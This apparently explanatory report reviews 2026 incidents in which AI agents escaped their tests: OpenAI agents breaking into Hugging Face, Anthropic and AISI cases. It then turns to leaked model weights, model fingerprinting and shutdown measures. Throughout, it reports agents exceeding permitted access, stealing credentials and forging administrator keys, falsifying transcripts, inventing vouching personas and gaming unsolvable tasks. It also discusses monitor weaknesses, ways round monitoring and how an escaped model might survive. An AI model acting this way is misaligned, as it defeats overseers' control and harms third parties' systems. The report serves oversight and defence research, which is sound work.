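On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Investigators found that agents had obtained administrator access, and OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt store went online, agents had reached the internet through it again, and they soon started a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents' messages to one another mattered.

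How long the agents went undetected therefore depends on what counts as detection. It took about 14 days for anyone to see the messages, 46 for security staff to see them, and 69 for OpenAI to shut the tests down for good. The first figure happens to equal Mandiant's worldwide median for how long ordinary intruders go undetected. OpenAI found the activity fairly early but did not recognise how serious it was. The break-in at Hugging Face began exactly two weeks after staff let the run continue.

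That is a poor result for such a well-resourced company, given that conditions favoured the searchers. The agents ran on OpenAI's own servers, which recorded their written reasoning. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Agents that hid from the staff could probably have lasted longer.

Some of the delay looks easy to fix. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding agents rather than research tests. It has since extended the monitoring, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate was made with hindsight, and an earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

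The agents met on an old German-language wiki as well as in the package store. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over the wiki in May and made some edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this long before the public learned of it in September.

### Two companies and one intruder

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for ways to cheat on their test gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private code and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The group grew without copying itself, because OpenAI was already running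 tens of thousands of agents and some of them came across the board.

Hugging Face detected the intruder largely with its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. The Decoder says these took two and a half days, while Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says four and a half. The two accounts may count from different starting points, since the agents were online for several days before they got into Hugging Face's servers. Either way, the agents averaged one action every 12 to 22 seconds, which suggests that the attacker was automated but doesn't show who owned it.

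Willison notes that when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

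Until then, Hugging Face could shut the intruder out of its own systems but could not switch off the model, and OpenAI, which could, did not know that the model had attacked anyone. The companies connected their investigations nine days after the break-in began. This was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July came from later activity that had played no part in the attack. If the agents had stayed quiet after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that they were responsible.

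The attack had ended about a week before OpenAI made the connection. METR found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

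In each test, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. The agents broke in using mostly basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

An outside defence stopped part of one attack. An agent published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real computers, and the agent had used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

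Anthropic could run its search because it had kept its logs. If it had deleted them after 90 days, as many organisations do, it would have lost anything from before 24 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later scan raised the total to four incidents, which suggests that the first review had missed one. If the software wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, it would produce about 480 false alarms alongside the four real cases, few enough for staff to read.

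### Odd traffic at AISI

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs (8%). These were 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found none in the other 44 runs. It counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

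In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

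The agent's use of Tor to get around network restrictions triggered the alert. An agent that sent its messages through an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, since AISI had no real-time monitoring of the tests.

### What METR had expected

METR gathered the evidence for its four-company assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026, before the earliest of these incidents. It concluded, based partly on an experiment at Anthropic, that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside the company playing the part of a model trying to run without permission.

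Rein found that an agent could use an employee's permissions to start a job outside the monitoring system, with enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. The monitoring could not reliably catch any particular attempt. But the agent would need to take many actions to achieve much, and Rein estimated that the company would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most.

Suppose a rogue deployment takes 100 actions a day and each action has an independent 0.2% chance of exposing it. It would have about a 25% chance of lasting a week (0.998⁷⁰⁰) and about a 6% chance of lasting two.

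METR also doubted that the agents could survive an investigation once somebody became suspicious. Their command histories, cloud records and bills would all have to be consistent with one another. In METR's tests, agents disguised commands in ways that attracted attention and gave explanations that did not withstand scrutiny. Rein also compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could hardly distinguish the two groups.

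OpenAI's agents only partly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because staff had started their runs but had not given them permission to work together or go online. Someone noticed within about two weeks, which is consistent with Rein's estimate, but that estimate assumes that a company acts on what it notices. The July attack also showed that hundreds of agents could divide up work over several days. It is much weaker evidence that they could have hidden from a serious investigation, because they left 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's own server.

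METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. The reviews it has published since the original study are narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed only Anthropic and used only the company's own report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it covers AI that speeds up AI research. Neither review shows whether agents could now withstand a search, so the four-company finding still rests on evidence from March.

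### Why the agents were easy to stop

In the Hugging Face case, the models that chose the agents' steps stayed on servers that OpenAI controlled. About five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, responders began ending the test runs, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. They did not have to find each agent separately. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers, but it only carried out commands, and without the model nothing could send it any.

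Neither company's account describes an agent copying model weights out, and Anthropic says none of its models did. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI each require two people to approve access to the weights, so an agent using one employee's permissions could not simply take them. The agents were trying to pass their tests and did not seem to be trying to stay in operation. Many had finished before anyone looked for them.

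Even so, OpenAI needed ten days to shut down every version of the main model. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked away. On 29 July they found another version still in light use on the company's own servers, which they had missed in their first count.

The agents also left behind a digital key from the earlier attack. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found it and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A damage assessment therefore has to cover stolen credentials and abandoned accounts as well as running agents.

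### Agents on private machines

Dependence on a provider also limits agents that run on private computers but send each request to a company's model. AISI's agents ran on AISI's machines but used models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI stopped them by shutting down the runs and disabling its own access to the most capable models. The developers could presumably have cut off that access too.

A provider could cut off every copy of such an agent without knowing where any of them were, but it would first have to distinguish their requests from those of its ordinary customers, many of whom also run agents all day. It is unclear how many unauthorised agents of this kind there are. Providers are in the best position to count them, because the agents run on computers with many different owners and only the provider sees requests from all of them.

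Anthropic says the normal safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it tested. That reviewer works only for customers who turn it on, and someone who deliberately releases an agent is unlikely to do so.

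Agents may also be able to change accounts. In July one OpenAI agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in one public dataset and shared them with the other agents. If an agent found credentials for a model provider this way, closing the account it was using would cut off an innocent customer, and the agent could switch to another account. 80,000 Hours describes a simpler substitution by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had instructions to use a particular older model for a task, but the account for that model had run out of credit, so Claude searched online for a free model and used that instead.

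Providers would be much more likely to cut an agent off completely if they cooperated. Suppose an agent has accounts with three providers, each with an independent 90% chance of recognising it within a month. If they work separately, the chance that all three cut it off is 73%. If the first to recognise it can tell the others how to identify it, the chance rises to 99.9%. Even if every provider cut it off, an agent that could switch to a model stored on its own machine could keep running.

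### What outside investigators could check

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and, The Decoder reports, contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. This makes a publicity stunt an unlikely explanation for the Hugging Face case, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one, meant to show off powerful new models.

Much of the timeline rests on the companies' own accounts. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. They had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the explanation of why nobody stopped the run on 27 June comes only from OpenAI.

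The records may contain errors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be true if the logs correctly recorded what the agent typed while the computer did something else.

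In September, Anthropic announced an eight-week independent investigation by METR, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans a review by METR. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Faulty tests or bad conduct

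Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models were falsely told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute making a broader version of this argument: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She worries that calling the agents "rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

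OpenAI's figures strongly support this view. Of the 898 tasks in its test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. In a later experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside the task when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products.

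The faulty set-ups explain only part of this behaviour. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their task. At AISI, agents went beyond the intended scope in some runs even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use, and some of this probing had earned rewards.

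Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour at several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix, because the developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. Since the first disclosures, Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, has reported two further incidents at OpenAI, and UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* has reported one at Meta.

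The two explanations are compatible. Bad set-ups gave the agents a reason to cheat and a way out of their tests, and training had made some models more likely to use it. Anthropic's newest model in these incidents stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which is encouraging, but this was only one run.

Which cause is more important affects how hard future cases will be to find and stop. If faulty tests are the main cause, future cases should be concentrated on a few developers' and testers' servers, where better monitoring can find them and one organisation can end them. If the models' conduct is the main cause, similar behaviour could appear wherever customers give agents difficult tasks and broad access, on computers whose owners keep fewer records than OpenAI or Anthropic.

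## Leaked model weights

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 because the models directing them ran on its own servers. If somebody copied a model's weights and ran them elsewhere, the developer could not shut that copy down. Searchers would have to find the machine running it, along with any copies that nobody was running.

### A copy on a disk and a copy in use

The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits each one takes up. Developers often use 16 bits, but they can round the numbers to four bits, a kind of compression called quantization, and the model still works fairly well. At four bits each, one trillion parameters take up 500 GB:

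10¹² × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes

A pocket-sized drive can hold the weights. Once the drive is in a drawer, searchers have little to go on except informants and any records of the copying.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the accelerators' memory. A common server has eight H100 accelerators with 80 GB each. The total of 640 GB is enough to hold the weights and leave 140 GB for the text the model is working on. At 1.3 kW per H100, the server draws about 10 kW, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

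A running copy therefore has a signature, but it is far too small for the methods that find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes unreliable below 10,000 H100s, which is enough to run 1,250 copies. A single copy's power use and heat would not distinguish it from a small business.

Scher and Thiergart ask whether monitoring under a treaty should start at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. Even 1,000 could run 125 copies. The draft treaty that would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s would still allow two copies to run unmonitored in one building.

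Leading developers do not usually publish the size of their models, and some models may have far more than a trillion parameters. A model with ten trillion would take up 5 TB at four bits per parameter and need about ten such servers, which would draw roughly 100 kW. That many servers would be harder to house, but many ordinary businesses use as much power.

Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring running models requires covering every instance, which may be possible only while the weights stay in a few known buildings. Keeping them there would require security that could stop the most capable governments, and building it could take many years.

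### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. The largest had 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, and users promptly put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face.

CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon offered the weights. In a torrent, people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so no single company stores it for everybody. Someone asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link.

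Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that one repository (an online project folder) went offline after an early removal request. The head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove another repository. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of other users' copies of that repository and said that most or all of the copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

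Meta's takedown notices worked where a company received them and was willing to act. They made the weights harder to find on two of the best-known sites, but a torrent has no host to notify, and neither Meta nor GitHub could delete copies people had already downloaded. Members of 4chan were already saying they had LLaMA running on their own machines. Meta had no way to count the copies, so it could not have known how many remained.

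In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere.

Neither case tested how well a determined search would work. Meta sent copyright letters, and no police force searched for copies of LLaMA. Many people wanted a copy and saw no harm in keeping one. A government that treated possession as a serious crime would probably persuade most of them to delete their copies, but it would still have trouble checking that they had.

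Developers may be able to make a stolen file less useful. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) discusses models that work properly only with a secret key held in the device. But researchers later worked out information about the key in one such design without reading the key. Cutting off keys and updates also does not disable usable weights that somebody has already extracted.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft or leak of its most capable weights since the LLaMA leak. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who keeps the file on a disk leaves investigators very little to detect, and a company may prefer not to announce a loss.

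American companies have complained publicly about a different kind of copying, called distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes rivals who collect a model's answers and use them to train a cheaper one. This doesn't require the original model's weights, and the new model has its own, so a search for the original file would not find it.

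### Thousands of legitimate servers

Anyone looking for a stolen model would first come across many models that people are running with permission. Developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba have released weights that anyone can download, and free programs make them easy to run at home. Air and colleagues note that a self-copying agent would cause large file transfers and unusual use of accelerators, but that AI companies routinely move models and run them on GPU servers.

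The best counts cover one such program, Ollama. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common set-ups let anyone on the internet use it without a password. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for these open servers daily for a year from 14 February 2025. They tried Ollama's usual port (a numbered channel for network traffic) at every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, and requested the list of models and the software version from each machine that responded.

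They found 152,137 different addresses over the year, but only 16,059 were online on the last day. About a quarter appeared on only one day each, and half appeared on five days or fewer. On average, 775 addresses joined and 761 left each day, so the total grew slowly despite the rapid turnover of machines.

A second survey, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of them (13%) accounted for three quarters of all sightings. As with Conficker, the total is many times the number online at any one time.

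Most of the models on these servers were small. The one that Xu and colleagues saw most often takes up 271 MB. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters and that 72% of the compressed formats it observed used four bits. At four bits, a model of that size would take up 4 to 7 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Size is a useful first filter because few of these machines are likely to have the memory for a 500 GB model.

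The same filter would not help with a smaller escaped model, and the scans also have large blind spots. Xu and colleagues say their scan missed machines behind firewalls or home routers, servers that require a password, servers on ports they did not check, and servers using IPv6, the newer address system. It also covered only Ollama, while many professional operators use other programs. The scans find servers that people left open, usually through carelessness, and anyone trying to hide one would probably be more careful.

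Finding an open server does not always reveal who owns it. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 19% of the machines. Hosting companies could help with many of the others, since the ten largest cloud and hosting providers made up 47% of the daily sightings in Xu and colleagues' survey. Warning the owners directly would probably achieve less. Of the addresses running versions with any of five known security flaws, at most 2.9% had been patched by the end of the study.

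### Recognising a particular model

A server normally reports the name of its model, but the operator can choose any name. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 hosted versions of 13 open models and found that 92 matched their labels. One host was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of a Meta model. Asking a model what it is can also fail. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) mentions about 300 attempts to get an anonymous model to identify itself, none of which produced a credible answer.

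Investigators can use a fingerprint instead, meaning a pattern in a model's answers or inner workings that persists from one copy to another. Parikh's method uses one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but one that says "petrichor" where others say "lavender" tends to say it again. For each known model, the method adds up this score over all the answers:

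log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

n is the number of times the known model gave that answer in earlier tests, and N is the total number of times it answered the question. V is one more than the number of different answers the models gave between them. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The model with the highest total is the best match.

Suppose each model has answered a question eight times and V is 20. If model A said "petrichor" six times, the fraction is 6.1/10, or 0.61. If model B never said it, the fraction is 0.1/10, or 0.01. A single answer of "petrichor" therefore makes A 61 times as good a match as B. A few dozen such answers are usually enough to pick one model out of 94.

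*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) presents a way to identify the model behind an AI agent without access to the suspect machine. It replaces the puzzles that many websites use to check that visitors are human with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, such as one asking the visitor to pick an African animal. GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18. The test could work on agents that no scan can reach, as long as they visit a website that uses it.

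These methods are less reliable outside the conditions in which researchers tested them. Hidden instructions telling a model to be "a helpful assistant", or giving it a name and personality, cut Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* found that answers to an older set of eight questions did not distinguish two versions of the same Chinese model. Parikh's method always names the closest model on its list, so it would misidentify any model not on the list.

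A developer can make a stolen model easier to identify by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested two such methods on 48 models that people had altered after release, and the secret answer appeared only a little over half the time. Some patterns in a model's answers are harder to remove. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that reads a code from the meaning of a model's replies instead of their exact wording, and the code survived when the model was compressed to four bits.

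Investigators can do much better if they have the weights, for example from a seized server. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which changes a long list of internal numbers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each layer changes the numbers, how that change compares with the previous layer's, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. It then compares the resulting pattern with the original model's. This pattern stays similar after further training, compression or the removal of parts of the model.

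| Evidence | Access needed | Tested on | Errors | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | The agent has to visit the searcher's website | 25 models, 10 questions | 1% of identifications wrong | Yan and colleagues |
| One-word answers | Searchers have to be able to question the model | 94 models, 40 questions | 7.5% of identifications wrong | Parikh |
| Planted secret answers | Searchers have to be able to question the model | 48 altered models | 42–48% missed | *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* |
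| Direct comparison of weights | Searchers need the file | Up to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 6–8% of related pairs missed, no false matches | Tang and colleagues |
| Changes from layer to layer | Searchers have to run the model and record its internal numbers | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | None | Tang and colleagues |

Finding no false matches among 672 pairs still allows for a true false-match rate of up to about 0.4%, and the main tests used models of only 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Results also depend on how the test is set up. One older method, REEF, scored 100% in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, which tested whether the true ancestor was the best match. Tang and colleagues used REEF to decide whether two models were related at all, which is what an investigator with an unknown model needs to know, and it wrongly classified every unrelated pair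 as related.

Sending prompts to models on other people's servers may also require legal permission. Xu and colleagues requested only lists and version numbers and sent no prompts, partly to limit their effect on the machines. If investigators had permission to prompt 16,000 open servers, a test that wrongly matched 1% of them would produce 160 false alarms, few enough to check by other means.

A fingerprint shows which model is running, but not whether its operator has permission. An escaped copy of an openly released model would look the same as thousands of legitimate ones. If the developer has never released the weights, a match on a private server would be strong evidence of theft, but a match with an agent on a website would not, since most agents using that model would belong to ordinary customers. The developer could in principle check its records to see whether its own servers had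 produced the agent's answers, and a missing answer would be a very good lead.

### Could an escaped model last?

AI safety researchers disagree about how long a model could keep itself running after escaping from its developer. Some think it would always be short of computing power and pursued by companies and governments with far more computers. It would have to earn or steal money, pay for machines and replace the ones it lost, and it would leave more traces as it did more work.

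Others reply that the world has too many accelerators in too many places for anyone to watch them all. Some companies rent them out with few identity checks, and one copy of a model needs only one server. If copies of an escaped model worked in hundreds of separate groups, each with its own money and machines, finding one group might not lead to the next. They also point out that governments have rarely eliminated every member of a hacker network or an insurgency, even with great effort.

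Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that about a million AI chips were unaccounted for, enough for 125,000 eight-chip servers. Running 1,000 copies of a leaked model, each on one such server, would take 8,000 chips, or 0.04% of the 20.2 million in the same estimate. An escaped model running at that scale would be very hard to remove completely, but it would also be very small compared with the legitimate AI industry.

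Searchers could make it expensive to keep a leaked model running even if they never found every copy. At roughly $30,000 a chip, eight H100s cost $240,000. If searchers seized each server after 60 days on average, a copy would have to earn $4,000 a day to replace its chips, compared with about $330 a day if servers lasted two years. Renting servers avoids the purchase and hijacking them is free, but their owners can switch them off.

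An agent that still depended on a provider's account would cost much less to run. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one might use about $75 of output a day. They also expect weight theft to become less important as models gain more of their ability from long reasoning on each task. That would support the sceptics' view, because a copy confined to one server could not do as much reasoning as the same model in its developer's data centres.

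The law might slow a shutdown, because a cloud company that discovered an AI system among its paying customers might have no legal duty to remove it if the system had committed no crime. The company could still end the contract, and banks and card companies could refuse the system's payments. Stealing money or breaking into computers would give the system more ways to pay its bills, but it would also give the police a reason to act.

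Much of the disagreement is about what counts as surviving. People who expect an escaped model to survive only at the margins mostly doubt that it could grow powerful. Many of those who doubt that anyone could remove every copy agree, and don't claim that the model would control a large share of the world's chips or necessarily do serious harm.

The LLaMA leak suggests that copies of a file can last indefinitely, but people kept those copies because they wanted them. Stored weights cannot run themselves, so if searchers stopped every running copy, the model could return only if a person, or another program with access to a stored file, started it again.

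## Proposals for stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

When searchers find one running copy of a leaked model, they can usually ask whoever owns or hosts the machine to switch it off. If there were thousands of copies in many countries, some would be on machines that nobody had identified or whose owners refused to help. Researchers have therefore considered measures that could affect every copy at once, such as shutting down the internet. These would do far more damage than targeted measures, and none looks reliable.

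### Accounts, networks, power and chips

The table lists the main targeted measures. The speeds are rough estimates for cases where whoever has to act is willing and knows which account or building is involved.

| Measure | Who could take it | Speed | Legal basis in the United States | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | Its contract with the customer, or a court order | Yes |
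| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to hours | The issuer's control of its own system | Yes |
| Isolate a network | Its owner or internet provider | Minutes to hours | The owner's consent, a contract or a court order | Yes |
| Cut power to a site | The site's operator or the electricity company | Minutes, but much longer if the site has backup power | The operator's consent, or probably a court order | Partly |
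| Switch off chips remotely | Whoever licensed the chips | Depends on how long licences last | Probably a new law | No |

Revoking an agent's credentials (passwords and digital keys) works wherever the agent is running. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. But a stolen model on a private server needs credentials only to use other people's systems, so revoking them would not stop it from running.

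An intruder may also be able to make new credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stole the signing key for the company's package store and forged new administrator credentials less than a week after the company had rebuilt the store and revoked its agents' credentials.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials had already identified. Even then, the site might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

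Backup power could also give an AI system time to copy itself elsewhere. If a site's generators ran for 24 hours, a link of one gigabit per second could send a 500 GB file of weights about 21 times in that period. Officials should therefore disconnect the network before they cut the power.

No government can yet switch off AI chips remotely. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that a regulator could stop them by refusing to renew their licences. If licences lasted 30 days and expired at different times, a refusal would stop half of the chips within about 15 days and the rest within 30. One-day licences would stop them all within a day, but a fault in the licensing system could stop every honest customer's chips just as quickly.

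*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest readiness rating, meaning they lack even working prototypes. Axios, however, reports that versions of the technology exist, though engineers would have to strengthen them against circumvention. The roughly 20 million AI chips already sold would lack these controls unless their owners replaced or modified them. The paper gives its highest readiness rating to controls that a data centre's operator installs on site, but these require the operator's cooperation or an inspector in the building.

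### Who could order a shutdown

Under a bill that members of the U.S. Congress drafted in July 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that an order could start with limits on the model's speed, computing power or users. Events that would allow an order include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also lists the less drastic option of moving whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

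Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have 15 days to report an incident. In that time, a system that replicated as fast as those in the earlier examples could make several copies of itself.

The bill would help most with models that developers still run themselves. To stop a stolen copy on somebody else's machine, officials would need some other authority over the machine's owner. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more broadly for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that even the decision is poorly defined, because it is unclear who would make it, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

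Hale (2026) reported in September that the UK government had rejected calls for a national off switch. The objection in the article's headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A national switch could still be useful, since copies of an American model might be running in British data centres.

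### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens humanity. All three are measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The paper does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to them.

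The most destructive of the three proposals is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in wires and circuits below. The fastest part of the pulse is the most dangerous to electronics and can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a wire 1 cm long would pick up roughly 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which could permanently damage small components. Devices with long cables would be more vulnerable.

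Buildings weaken the pulse. Engineers measure the effect in decibels (dB):

Shielding in dB = 20 × log₁₀(field outside / field inside)

A windowless building with metal walls provides about 20 dB of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and brick provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suggests that the construction of large computing facilities may shield them particularly well, so the most obvious targets could be among the hardest to damage. Power lines are much more exposed, and a blackout would stop any machine without its own electricity supply.

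Beyond a certain size, a larger nuclear bomb does not produce a much stronger electromagnetic pulse. To reach the peak strength on the ground, the bomb has to explode less than 100 km up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million km², so covering it at that strength would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer's estimate is 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need to recover after each explosion, and nobody knows how long that would take.

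No one can know how many computers an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would disable without trying it. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. People would lose much of the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while any shielded copies might keep working. If responders knew where the copies were, they could cut the power there instead. Vermeer concludes that nuclear pulses may not be a viable option, and it is hard to think of a realistic case where they would be.

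### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to cause one: attacking routing, domain names or physical connections.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach. A few very large networks connect the others. If all of these large networks stopped advertising their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically, and a capable AI might arrange routes through smaller networks.

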